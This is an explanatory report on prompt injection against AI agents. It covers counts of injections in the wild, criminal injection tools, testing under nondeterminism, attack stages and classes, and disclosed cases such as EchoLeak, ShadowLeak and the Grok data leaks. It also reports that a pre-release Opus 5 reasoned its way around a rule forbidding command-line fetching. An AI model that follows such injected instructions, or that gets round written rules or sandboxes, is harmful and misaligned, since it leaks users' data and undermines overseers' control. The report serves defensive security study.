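In a study published in April 2026, Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software selected pages containing typical injection phrases, Google's model Gemini assessed the purpose of each suspicious text, and people reviewed the results. Many of the injections were pranks or were meant to make AI assistants promote a business or to keep AI agents off a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files. Most of these malicious texts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

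Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no underlying count, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many.

Khodayari and colleagues do provide counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. With results from two other search services, they collected 15,387 injections and sorted them by purpose:

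| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Improve a reputation or promote content | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The figures add up to more than the total because some injections have more than one purpose. Site operators placed about 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many wanted to protect their content from scraping. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections collected.

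These searches could miss the attacks that matter most to the office assistant. Neither covers private email, and both rely on familiar phrases. A malicious site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. The counts are therefore minimums for the public web and provide almost no evidence about attacks on particular companies.

### Detections and criminal tools

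Check Point Research's July 2026 report makes a stronger claim, that indirect injection has moved into "routine use" over the past year. It bases this partly on the roughly 15,300 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Those injections show that the technique is in regular use, but the great majority were unrelated to data theft. The report also cites ten confirmed cases of injections aimed at fraud, data destruction or the theft of API keys. These come from the security company Forcepoint, which published its findings in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

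Check Point Research reports, in a summary dated 14 July 2026, that its security products detected about five times as many long malicious prompts in May as in March, reaching nearly 1% of the prompts observed. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point Research takes this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, since injections in documents and web pages tend to come with a lot of surrounding text. That interpretation is reasonable, but the rise covers only two months, and a detection doesn't show that the filter was right or that an agent would have followed the prompt.

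Criminals have also begun to advertise tools that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) relies on research, reported by Proofpoint in July, that found these tools offered on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. Criminals evidently see a market, and buyers would need little skill to use the tools.

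The advertisements do not show that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether agents would process the hidden text in one sample PDF as its makers intended. Underhill notes that Proofpoint had not established that the techniques were widely exploited. Proofpoint does mention one case from the web, which Unit 42 (2026) had disclosed earlier in the year, in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

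Legitimate businesses also use prompt injection. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, across 31 companies, of instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link could add a lasting note to an assistant's memory that the company was a trusted source. Such a note could benefit the company even if it only slightly changed the assistant's recommendations.

### Attempts and confirmed losses

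The web searches count texts, Check Point Research's figures count detections, and Proofpoint describes products for sale, so none of them measures how many people or companies have lost data or money to prompt injection.

Attackers are interested in what agents can reach, but they don't need prompt injection to get it. Confirmed damage is easier to find from conventional attacks on the software around AI models than from prompt injection. Check Point Research reports that a compromise of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different AI providers, exposed all the login credentials it was handling for its customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

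Google expects injection attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to reduce their costs. Proofpoint also expects more criminals to target AI systems as companies adopt them. The resulting losses will be hard to count, because theft by injection can look like normal work. If the office assistant emailed the customer list to a stranger, the mail server would record an ordinary message from the employee.

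## What does it mean for security that an agent chooses its own path?

An agent's path is the sequence of decisions and tool calls it makes in one run. The model chooses each step as it goes, so nobody sets the path in advance. Agents are also nondeterministic, so the same request can lead to different paths in different runs. Both properties make an agent harder to test, restrict and investigate, and nondeterminism means that an attack that fails once may work when repeated. But an agent that took the same path every time could still follow an attacker's instructions.

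### Why the same request can lead to different paths

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant on two occasions to deal with a complaint about a late delivery. The first time, it looks up the order and replies. The second time, it also looks up the customer's earlier orders and offers a refund. Four kinds of variation can cause this difference.

One is random sampling. The model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

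pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature setting. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at a temperature of 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. Small chances of an unusual action add up over a long task. If the assistant chose its usual action 95% of the time at each of eight steps, it would complete its usual path in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of runs.

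Setting the temperature to 0 should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces most of the effect to batching rather than to the common explanation that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The user can't control how busy the server is, so the rounding varies unpredictably.

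To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

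According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the chips running a model can also produce significantly different responses, especially in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can change the course of the reasoning. Neither source tested agents that call tools. Rounding should rarely change a tool call that scores well above the alternatives, but it could decide between two calls with nearly equal scores.

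Changing data is a more ordinary cause. Between the two requests, new emails may have arrived and a colleague may have edited the customer's record, so the model would have received a different context even though the employee typed the same words.

Finally, the maker of an online agent can replace its model at any time, and in some products the model can differ from one request to the next. For example, when a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic can have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead. Changing the model can affect security. In a test of browser agents described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, both without extra safeguards.

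A company could remove all four kinds of variation in a test by setting the temperature to 0, fixing the order of additions, freezing the mailbox and database, and keeping one version of the model. The assistant would then take the same path every time the employee made the same request. But if someone changed a single email, the assistant might take a different path, because the model chooses each step based on what is in its context.

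This last kind of variation is the reason to use an agent, since nobody can write out in advance how to handle every complaint. Prompt injection exploits the same variation. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a request for information, concludes that an organisation has to trust an agent's judgment as well as its execution. A conventional program also responds to data, and might send a different letter if an order is more than a week late, but a programmer wrote that condition and a reviewer can read it. A language model has no equivalent list of conditions for a reviewer to read.

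### More paths than anyone can test

Suppose the company gives the assistant six tools, and a task takes eight steps. If the assistant can use any tool at any step, the number of possible sequences is:

6⁸ = 1,679,616

Trying each sequence once, at one test a minute, would take more than three years. This count ignores the arguments, the values the model puts in each call, such as a customer's name or an email address. If every tool accepted just ten different arguments, there would be 60⁸ sequences, or about 168 trillion. But the email tool accepts any address and any text, so the number of sequences has no practical limit.

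The arguments an agent passes to its tools often matter more than the order in which it calls them. An agent can correctly answer a complaint by searching the mailbox, querying the database and sending an email, but it can also use that sequence to send the customer list to a stranger. A tester who tried every sequence of tools could therefore still miss the attack.

Conventional programs also have too many paths to test. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰ paths, or more than a million. Programmers therefore test each condition separately and read the code to establish that certain things can never happen. With an agent, testers can establish this by reading code only for the software around the model. For example, if none of the assistant's tools can delete a record or run arbitrary commands, the assistant can't delete a record, whatever its model generates.

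Testers have to rely on samples to check the model's own choices. Most of the 1.7 million sequences are pointless, such as sending eight emails in a row, so testers can concentrate on the likely ones. If the assistant leaked nothing in 3,000 runs on randomly chosen customer emails, the company could be 95% confident that it would leak in fewer than about 0.1% of runs on similar emails. This is useful evidence about accidental leaks but weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the unusual email on which the assistant fails.

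### Permissions for every path

The conventional program that answers complaints needs permission only to read the status of one order and send a standard reply to the address on it. The office assistant needs permission for every step its employer might want it to take. It may have to search the whole mailbox, look up any customer and write to any address. A single complaint requires only a small part of this access, but an attacker can use the rest through a prompt injection.

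Fixed permission rules can reduce this excess, but a rule that checks one call at a time may miss harm caused by a combination of calls. Reading the customer list and emailing someone outside the company are each sometimes legitimate, but together they could leak the list. Mia and colleagues note this limit in AgentSpec, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. It checks each step separately and doesn't predict unsafe states that arise only after several steps.

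Agents also find routes that nobody planned for, even without an attacker. Anthropic saw this when it monitored internal use of Opus 5 before release. In one case, a near-final version couldn't open a website with its web tool, so it fetched the site with a command-line program. Its instructions clearly prohibited this, but in its reasoning the model interpreted the rule as not applying. An earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted network access, but the sandbox blocked the connection.

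Anthropic found such attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to complete the user's task. Still, the two cases show why a company shouldn't treat an instruction in the system prompt as a permission, since the model could reason its way around the written rule but couldn't get past the network block that way.

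### Finding an attack among normal runs

Anomaly detection means learning what a system normally does and raising an alarm when it does something else. This works well for a program that makes the same three database requests every time, because a fourth request stands out. But the office assistant takes different paths in normal runs, so an unusual path is weak evidence of an attack.

False alarms become a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant completes 10,000 runs a day, one of which is an attack, and a detector flags 1% of normal runs. Staff would have to examine about 100 harmless runs to find the one attack, if the detector caught it at all. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce this work, but it would miss more attacks.

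An attack may also look normal. For a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the injection gets it to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so a detector would have to use the message's content, not the type of tool call, to determine that it mattered to the user.

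An agent with a narrow job is easier to monitor. If the office assistant replies only to the address on an order, a message to any other address is a clear warning sign. The more freedom an agent has, the less a detector can infer from any one step.

### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

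P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic has published figures that allow a check. On a benchmark of indirect injections from the security company Gray Swan and its partners, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts:

- Opus 5: 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The published figures are 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rounding could explain most of the gap between the predicted and published figures for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%, but it can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

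Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. It does not specify whether the attempts are different texts, repeats of one text or a mixture. Closely related attempts would tend to fail together, so 15 of them would be less likely to include a success than 15 independent ones.

Unequal odds across scenarios have the same effect. Imagine ten scenarios, in one of which the attack always works and in nine of which it never does. A single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. After 15 attempts the attacker has still succeeded in only one scenario out of ten, but the formula, applied to the average, predicts 79%. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of success in scenario i, p̄ is the average of these chances and N is the number of scenarios:

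(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The two sides are equal for k > 1 only if every scenario has the same chance of success per attempt. Extra attempts add little where the attacker has probably succeeded already, and nothing where success is impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol's results would fit a benchmark in which about 22% of scenarios had a 14% chance per attempt and the rest had none. Many other distributions would also fit, and the real one is probably less extreme.

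Other tests show the same pattern:

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success per attempt | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government hijacking test, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Computer use, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
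| Coding, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

The top two rows describe models that Anthropic has since replaced. The oldest figures come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%, a large increase, but far smaller than if every attempt had a 57% chance of success.

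The second row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks. The model reasoned at length before acting but had no additional safeguards. With safeguards, Shade's success rate was 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% for 200. In a separate test on coding tasks, it was 0% for both. Anthropic expected lower rates in practice because the test used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always find the injection. Shade's later attempts could build on earlier ones, which should have pushed the total above the formula's prediction. The total was instead below the prediction, which suggests that some scenarios were very hard to attack.

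An average success rate can hide a scenario in which attacks work much more often. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, and all the successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A company whose agent resembled that scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average, though most other companies would overestimate theirs.

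### Reproducing a reported flaw

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a conventional program usually sends the vendor an input that triggers it. The vendor runs the input, sees it fail, changes the code and checks that the failure is gone. With an agent, the vendor may run the reported attack once and see nothing wrong.

The retry formula shows how many runs the vendor needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, the number of runs must be at least:

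n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An attack that works 3.1% of the time takes 96 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that works 0.2% of the time takes 1,497. A vendor who gives up after ten failed attempts could therefore easily dismiss a real flaw.

Checking a repair takes just as long. If an attack used to work 3.1% of the time, ten failed attempts after an update are weak evidence of a fix, because ten failures in a row were already likely before the update. The vendor would need 96 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 3.1%. Even then, the result would apply only to that text in that context.

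A useful report of an attack has to give the number of attempts as well as successes. It also has to give the model version, the temperature and the complete context, including the documents the agent had retrieved. If the vendor has since updated the model, a failure to reproduce the attack may be due only to the update.

### Would a fully deterministic agent be safe?

Some of this work would be easier if agents were deterministic. A vendor with the exact context could reproduce a reported attack in one run, and one more run would show whether an update had stopped it. Developers could rerun recorded tasks after every change and know that any difference in an agent's path came from that change.

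Deterministic software is slower. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising either deterministic version, so the gap may narrow.

But determinism only ensures that the same context leads to the same action. If that action is to follow an instruction in a stranger's email, a deterministic assistant will follow it every time. For any text and context, p becomes 0 or 1. Repeating a failed attack would be useless, so the attacker would have to change the text and would keep any version that worked.

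Determinism would also help an attacker who rehearses on a copy of a mass-market agent, because an attack that worked on the copy could then be as dependable as an exploit for an unpatched program. If the agent is nondeterministic, an attack that works in 3.1% of rehearsals will probably fail on its first real use, and each further attempt risks discovery.

However, the rehearsal would have to match the victim's context closely. The attacker doesn't know which other emails are in the mailbox or how the employee will word the request, and even a small difference can change a model's output. Thinking Machines' experiment shows that rounding alone can do this. Even a deterministic agent can therefore be unpredictable to someone who doesn't know its exact input. This reduces the attacker's advantage but doesn't remove it, since some attacks work in many contexts. CAISI developed attacks in a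 simulated office workspace and found that they also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments.

Randomness is a poor defence because an attack with a 3.1% chance of success needs only about 32 attempts on average, and sending 32 emails costs almost nothing. Determinism helps with testing and investigation, but it wouldn't make the office assistant any better at telling the employee's instructions from a stranger's.

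### What the final answer can hide

An injected agent can do harm along the way and still finish with a normal-looking answer. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which, for most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if it both caused harm and concealed it. A program checked the tool calls to see whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the injection or the action, and the attack needed more than 7 on each. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. In the scenario with the contract deadline, a successful attack also left the message out of the summary, so the user received an ordinary-looking list of urgent emails without the most important one. The attackers had more information than they normally would, including the whole conversation up to that point, so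 the count shows that concealment is possible but not how common it is.

Mia and colleagues measured how far an agent's final answer can diverge from the steps before it. They built a test agent with tools and memory, in which Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) chose the tools and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion) wrote the final answers. They gave the agent harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, with and without three jailbreak methods, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the results.

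The attack method TRACE breaks a harmful task into smaller parts and revises the attack based on feedback. It raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.00% to 91.49%, but the share of final answers that gave harmful help was 13.46% without TRACE and 11.54% with it. The last two percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, in which case they differ by one task. Checking only the final answers would therefore have missed TRACE's effect on the plans.

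The gap was even wider when the agent used Self-Eval, a defence that has a model check for harmful content. Harmful final answers fell to 0% under all three attacks, but 93.62% of plans under TRACE were still unsafe. Under MINJA, an attack that plants notes in an agent's memory, 95.65% of the memory content was unsafe, and the agent retrieved the planted notes in every case.

The results for tool use are harder to interpret because the judge rated 75.00% of task-related tool interactions unsafe even without a jailbreak method, slightly more than the 68.42% under TRACE. The experiment shows that an agent can use tools unsafely and still give a safe final answer, but not that TRACE caused the unsafe tool use. Both models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may plan more safely.

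These hidden steps vary in seriousness. An unsafe plan does no harm if the agent never carries it out. An unsafe note in memory can affect later sessions, and a tool call may have an immediate, irreversible effect. A filter on the final answer runs too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

Someone investigating an incident therefore needs a record of the whole path. Most agents show a history of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They think the same of a model's written reasoning, which the leading providers usually don't show to users in full. They did not measure how well investigators cope with such logs. The agent's own explanation can't replace the record, because a compromised model may give a plausible but false account of its actions.

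The log also has to preserve what the agent retrieved, because an attacker can delete the malicious text from a web page after the attack, and a colleague may have overwritten the database record. If the company kept the full context of each step and can still run the same version of the model, an investigator can rerun the suspicious step many times, with and without the stranger's email. If the assistant generates the call to send out the customer list in 40 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email almost certainly caused the leak.

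## How does content an agent reads take control of it?

A stranger who can't log in to the office assistant can still influence it by writing something it will read. The text has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, and causes harm only if the model then generates output that helps the stranger, usually a tool call. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only one of the cases below involved a real attacker, and that attack ended before any code ran.

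### From a planted email to stolen data

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents, divide an attack into six stages. The theft of a customer list from the office assistant would go through them like this:

1. **Insertion.** The attacker puts malicious content where an agent may find it. Here, a stranger emails the company a complaint about a late delivery, with an instruction for AI assistants added to it.
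2. **Exposure and selection.** The agent comes across the content. The email sits in the inbox until an employee asks the assistant to answer the week's complaints. The mailbox search returns it along with the genuine ones, and the harness adds them all to the context.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The model treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as a message from someone with authority. In this case it takes on the stranger's task alongside the employee's.
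4. **Activation and action.** The content leads to a real effect. The assistant queries the database for the whole customer list and includes the result in its reply to the stranger. It acts as a confused deputy, making both tool calls with the employee's credentials.
5. **Persistence and propagation.** The attack outlasts the run or spreads to other systems. The assistant might save a note in its memory that the stranger is a trusted partner, which could affect later sessions. A one-off theft doesn't need this stage.
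6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** The company has to notice the theft, restrict the assistant's access and remove what the attack left behind, such as the email and the note. It can't get the list back.

The attacker controls only the first stage, so the attack can fail at several later points. The chance that one planted email leads to a theft is:

P(theft) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(carried out | followed)

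If the assistant retrieves the email half the time, follows its instructions in 2% of those cases and always has the permissions it needs, the theft succeeds 1% of the time. If an employee also has to approve every outgoing message and stops 90% of the malicious ones, the rate falls to 0.1%. Tests often ensure that the agent finds the injection, as Anthropic did in its computer-use test of Opus 4.6, so their success rates can overstate the risk from a single planted text.

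The email may wait in the inbox for weeks, but once the assistant reads it, the injection usually takes effect immediately or fails. Of the 57 prompt-injection attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 52 activate when the agent processes the text. But in 31 of 34 attacks on memory and document collections, the planted content takes effect only when the agent later retrieves it, so a test limited to one exchange can miss them.

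### Eight classes of attack

For their catalogue, Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98. They identified 284 distinct attacks in those sources and put each in one of eight classes, according to the mechanism decisive for its success.

| Class | What the attacker exploits | Distinct attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | Tools, their descriptions and the way an agent selects them | 70 | 21 |
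| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The model's confusion of data with instructions | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | Third-party software and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | Stored notes or the documents an agent searches | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | An agent's ability to run code or operate a computer | 24 | 10 |
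| Backdoors | Hidden behaviour that starts when a particular trigger appears | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | Messages that agents send each other | 18 | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The way an agent sets goals and breaks up a task | 11 | 4 |

The theft of the customer list counts as prompt injection because it depends on the model wrongly treating part of an email as an instruction. If the stranger had instead tampered with the email tool's description, it would be a tool attack.

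Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these counts reflect the research literature and do not measure how common or severe the attacks are in practice. The same malicious instruction on a web page, in an email and in a document can also count as a single attack if it exploits the same confusion each time. This may be why prompt injection has by far the most sources but not the most attacks.

A different team would probably get a different total. Two researchers independently listed 280 and 251 attacks from the sources, and only 164 matched. They agreed more often about the classes, choosing the same one for 79% of the 159 matching attacks that they could compare. The team then settled the differences by rechecking the sources.

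### Extra calls and altered calls

Some injections make an agent use a tool that its task doesn't require. Others only change what the agent does with the tools it was going to use anyway. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, call the first kind control-flow attacks and the second kind data-flow attacks. If Fᵤ is the set of tools needed for the user's task and Fₘ is the set needed for the attacker's, their definitions amount to:

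- control-flow attack: Fₘ contains at least one tool that is not in Fᵤ
- data-flow attack: Fₘ ⊆ Fᵤ

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant only to summarise the morning's complaints. The assistant needs only the mailbox search for this. An injection that gets it to send an email is a control-flow attack, which the company can prevent by withholding the email tool from summarising tasks.

That measure fails when the employee wants the complaints answered. The assistant then needs the database to look up each order and the email tool to reply. The theft described above requires no other tools or additional calls. The assistant was already going to make one query and send one reply to the stranger, who had written in as a customer. The injection only widens the query from one order to all customers and changes the text of the reply.

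An attack can also fall between these two examples. For example, the injection might make the assistant send the list to a different address in a second email. This attack uses no new tool, so it meets He and colleagues' definition of a data-flow attack, but it adds a call that an investigator can find.

| Effect of the injection | Example | What differs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a tool the task doesn't need | A request for a summary leads to an email | An unexpected tool appears |
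| The agent makes an extra call with a tool it needs | A second email goes to another address | There is one call too many |
| The agent changes a value in a call it needs | The reply to a complaint contains the customer list | Only the values differ |

Altered calls are the hardest to notice because the agent still calls the right tools, in the right order and the right number of times. An employee who has to approve the reply may not read it closely, because they were expecting a reply to that customer.

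Checking the values is also difficult, because outsiders legitimately supply many of them. A customer's email provides the order number and perhaps a new delivery address. He and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page properly determines which of them gets the message, but a message to Carol would be a sign of an attack, because the request allows only two recipients. An employee who asks the assistant to "deal with the complaints" has set no such limits, so a checker has to guess which refunds or addresses the employee would accept.

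In the extreme case, a user tells an agent to complete every item on a to-do list that an outsider can edit, so an attacker only has to add an item. He and colleagues exclude this case from the attacks their defence is meant to stop, because the user has authorised whatever the list contains. They also exclude attacks that need no tool call, such as text that gets a model to write a biased review of a paper.

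Altered calls give an attacker less freedom, because the attacker can misuse only the calls the task involves, and only with values the tools accept. If the database tool could return only one order per query, an altered query could expose one other customer's record but not the whole list.

### Where attackers put the text

Anything an agent reads can contain a prompt injection. Sources differ in who can write to them, how their text reaches the agent, and whether a person is likely to see it first.

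**Web pages** let anyone publish malicious content, but the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit. The effects can extend beyond the browser. Microsoft (2026) found a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, its open-source interface for building prototype agents. In an attack Microsoft named AutoJack, an untrusted page opened by a browsing agent could reach an MCP connection on the user's computer and start any program there.

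With email, the attacker can choose the victim and deliver the text directly. Calendar invitations work similarly, since an outsider can often send one to an employee's assistant without access to the company's systems.

**Shared documents** usually require more access, because the attacker must be able to edit a file or get someone to store it. But one document can affect many people if it is in a collection that the whole company's assistants search. Its text can enter the assistant's context when any employee asks about the subject, and it may look like internal material.

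**Support tickets** let strangers write to a company, and staff may have an agent process the tickets before anyone reads them. *Otto Support*, part of a series by the security-testing company Bishop Fox about a practice hacking challenge, lists ticket comments, emails and calendar invitations as typical carriers of prompt injection.

**Code under review** can contain instructions in places that the computer ignores when it runs the program, such as comments. Programmers propose changes to a shared project by submitting a pull request for others to review, and many now ask an agent to help with the review. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a July 2026 finding that hidden text in a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, could get a coding agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.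 Those permissions may cover far more than the project under review.

**Images** can carry instructions to models that process pictures. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, followed instructions in an image and leaked the user's chat messages and IP address. Three volunteers reproduced the leak on the first try. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact, which the blog disputed.

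Many of these carriers can also contain hidden text. A person sees only what the page displays, while software often extracts all the text and passes it to the model without the formatting that hid it. The employee who opens the stranger's email may therefore see only an ordinary complaint. However, hiding text can make the attack easier to detect, because software can search for text that people can't see, and such text is suspicious whatever its content.

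### Disclosed cases

Most public cases are demonstrations that researchers reported to the vendor. They are good evidence of what an attacker could do, but weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot retrieve other data and send it out in a web request, without the victim clicking anything (a "zero-click" attack). The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter, and the data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact.

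Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw in the online service and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore a researchers' demonstration, but the product it targeted was in use at many companies at the time.

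The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked if the user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims. Like Copilot, the agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

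More recently, in August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI showed that Grok would decrypt and follow encrypted instructions on a web page that a user had asked it to summarise. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the exposed data as the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix.

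Gridinsoft's more careful account describes the Grok case as a controlled test that exposed one conversation. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, makes it sound like a breach, linking it directly to harm and mentioning leaked chat histories. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a similar attack from the same week that exposed a password through Microsoft 365 Copilot. More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, researchers could still get data out of Copilot by another method.

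Agents that run code put more at risk than the contents of a conversation. For a brief called "Friendly Fire", Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the research institute AI Now had popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security problems, a task the agents are advertised for. An injection in the code got the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, despite their existing safeguards. The attack was a proof of concept, and AI Now reports no response from either company.

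The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate, so it does not fully support AI Now's conclusion that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work. It does support AI Now's advice against letting an agent that reads untrusted data run arbitrary code. Even if the agent could not run such code, an injection could still lead it to report that malicious code is safe.

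The July 2026 finding about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, involves a different kind of attack. Manifold Security found that another extension could forge a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. By default, the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

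Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the current version itself and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July. Manifold demonstrated the forged click, but The Hacker News does not mention any victims.

Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker contributes no text, because the prompts come with the extension. The model correctly carries out what appears to be the user's request. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups the finding with three others from the same ten days in July and argues that all four share one flaw. They may share a broad one, since in each case an agent acts for someone other than its user, but they need different fixes. Manifold says that one line of code would make the extension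 reject forged clicks, but no comparable fix exists for a model that follows instructions in an email.

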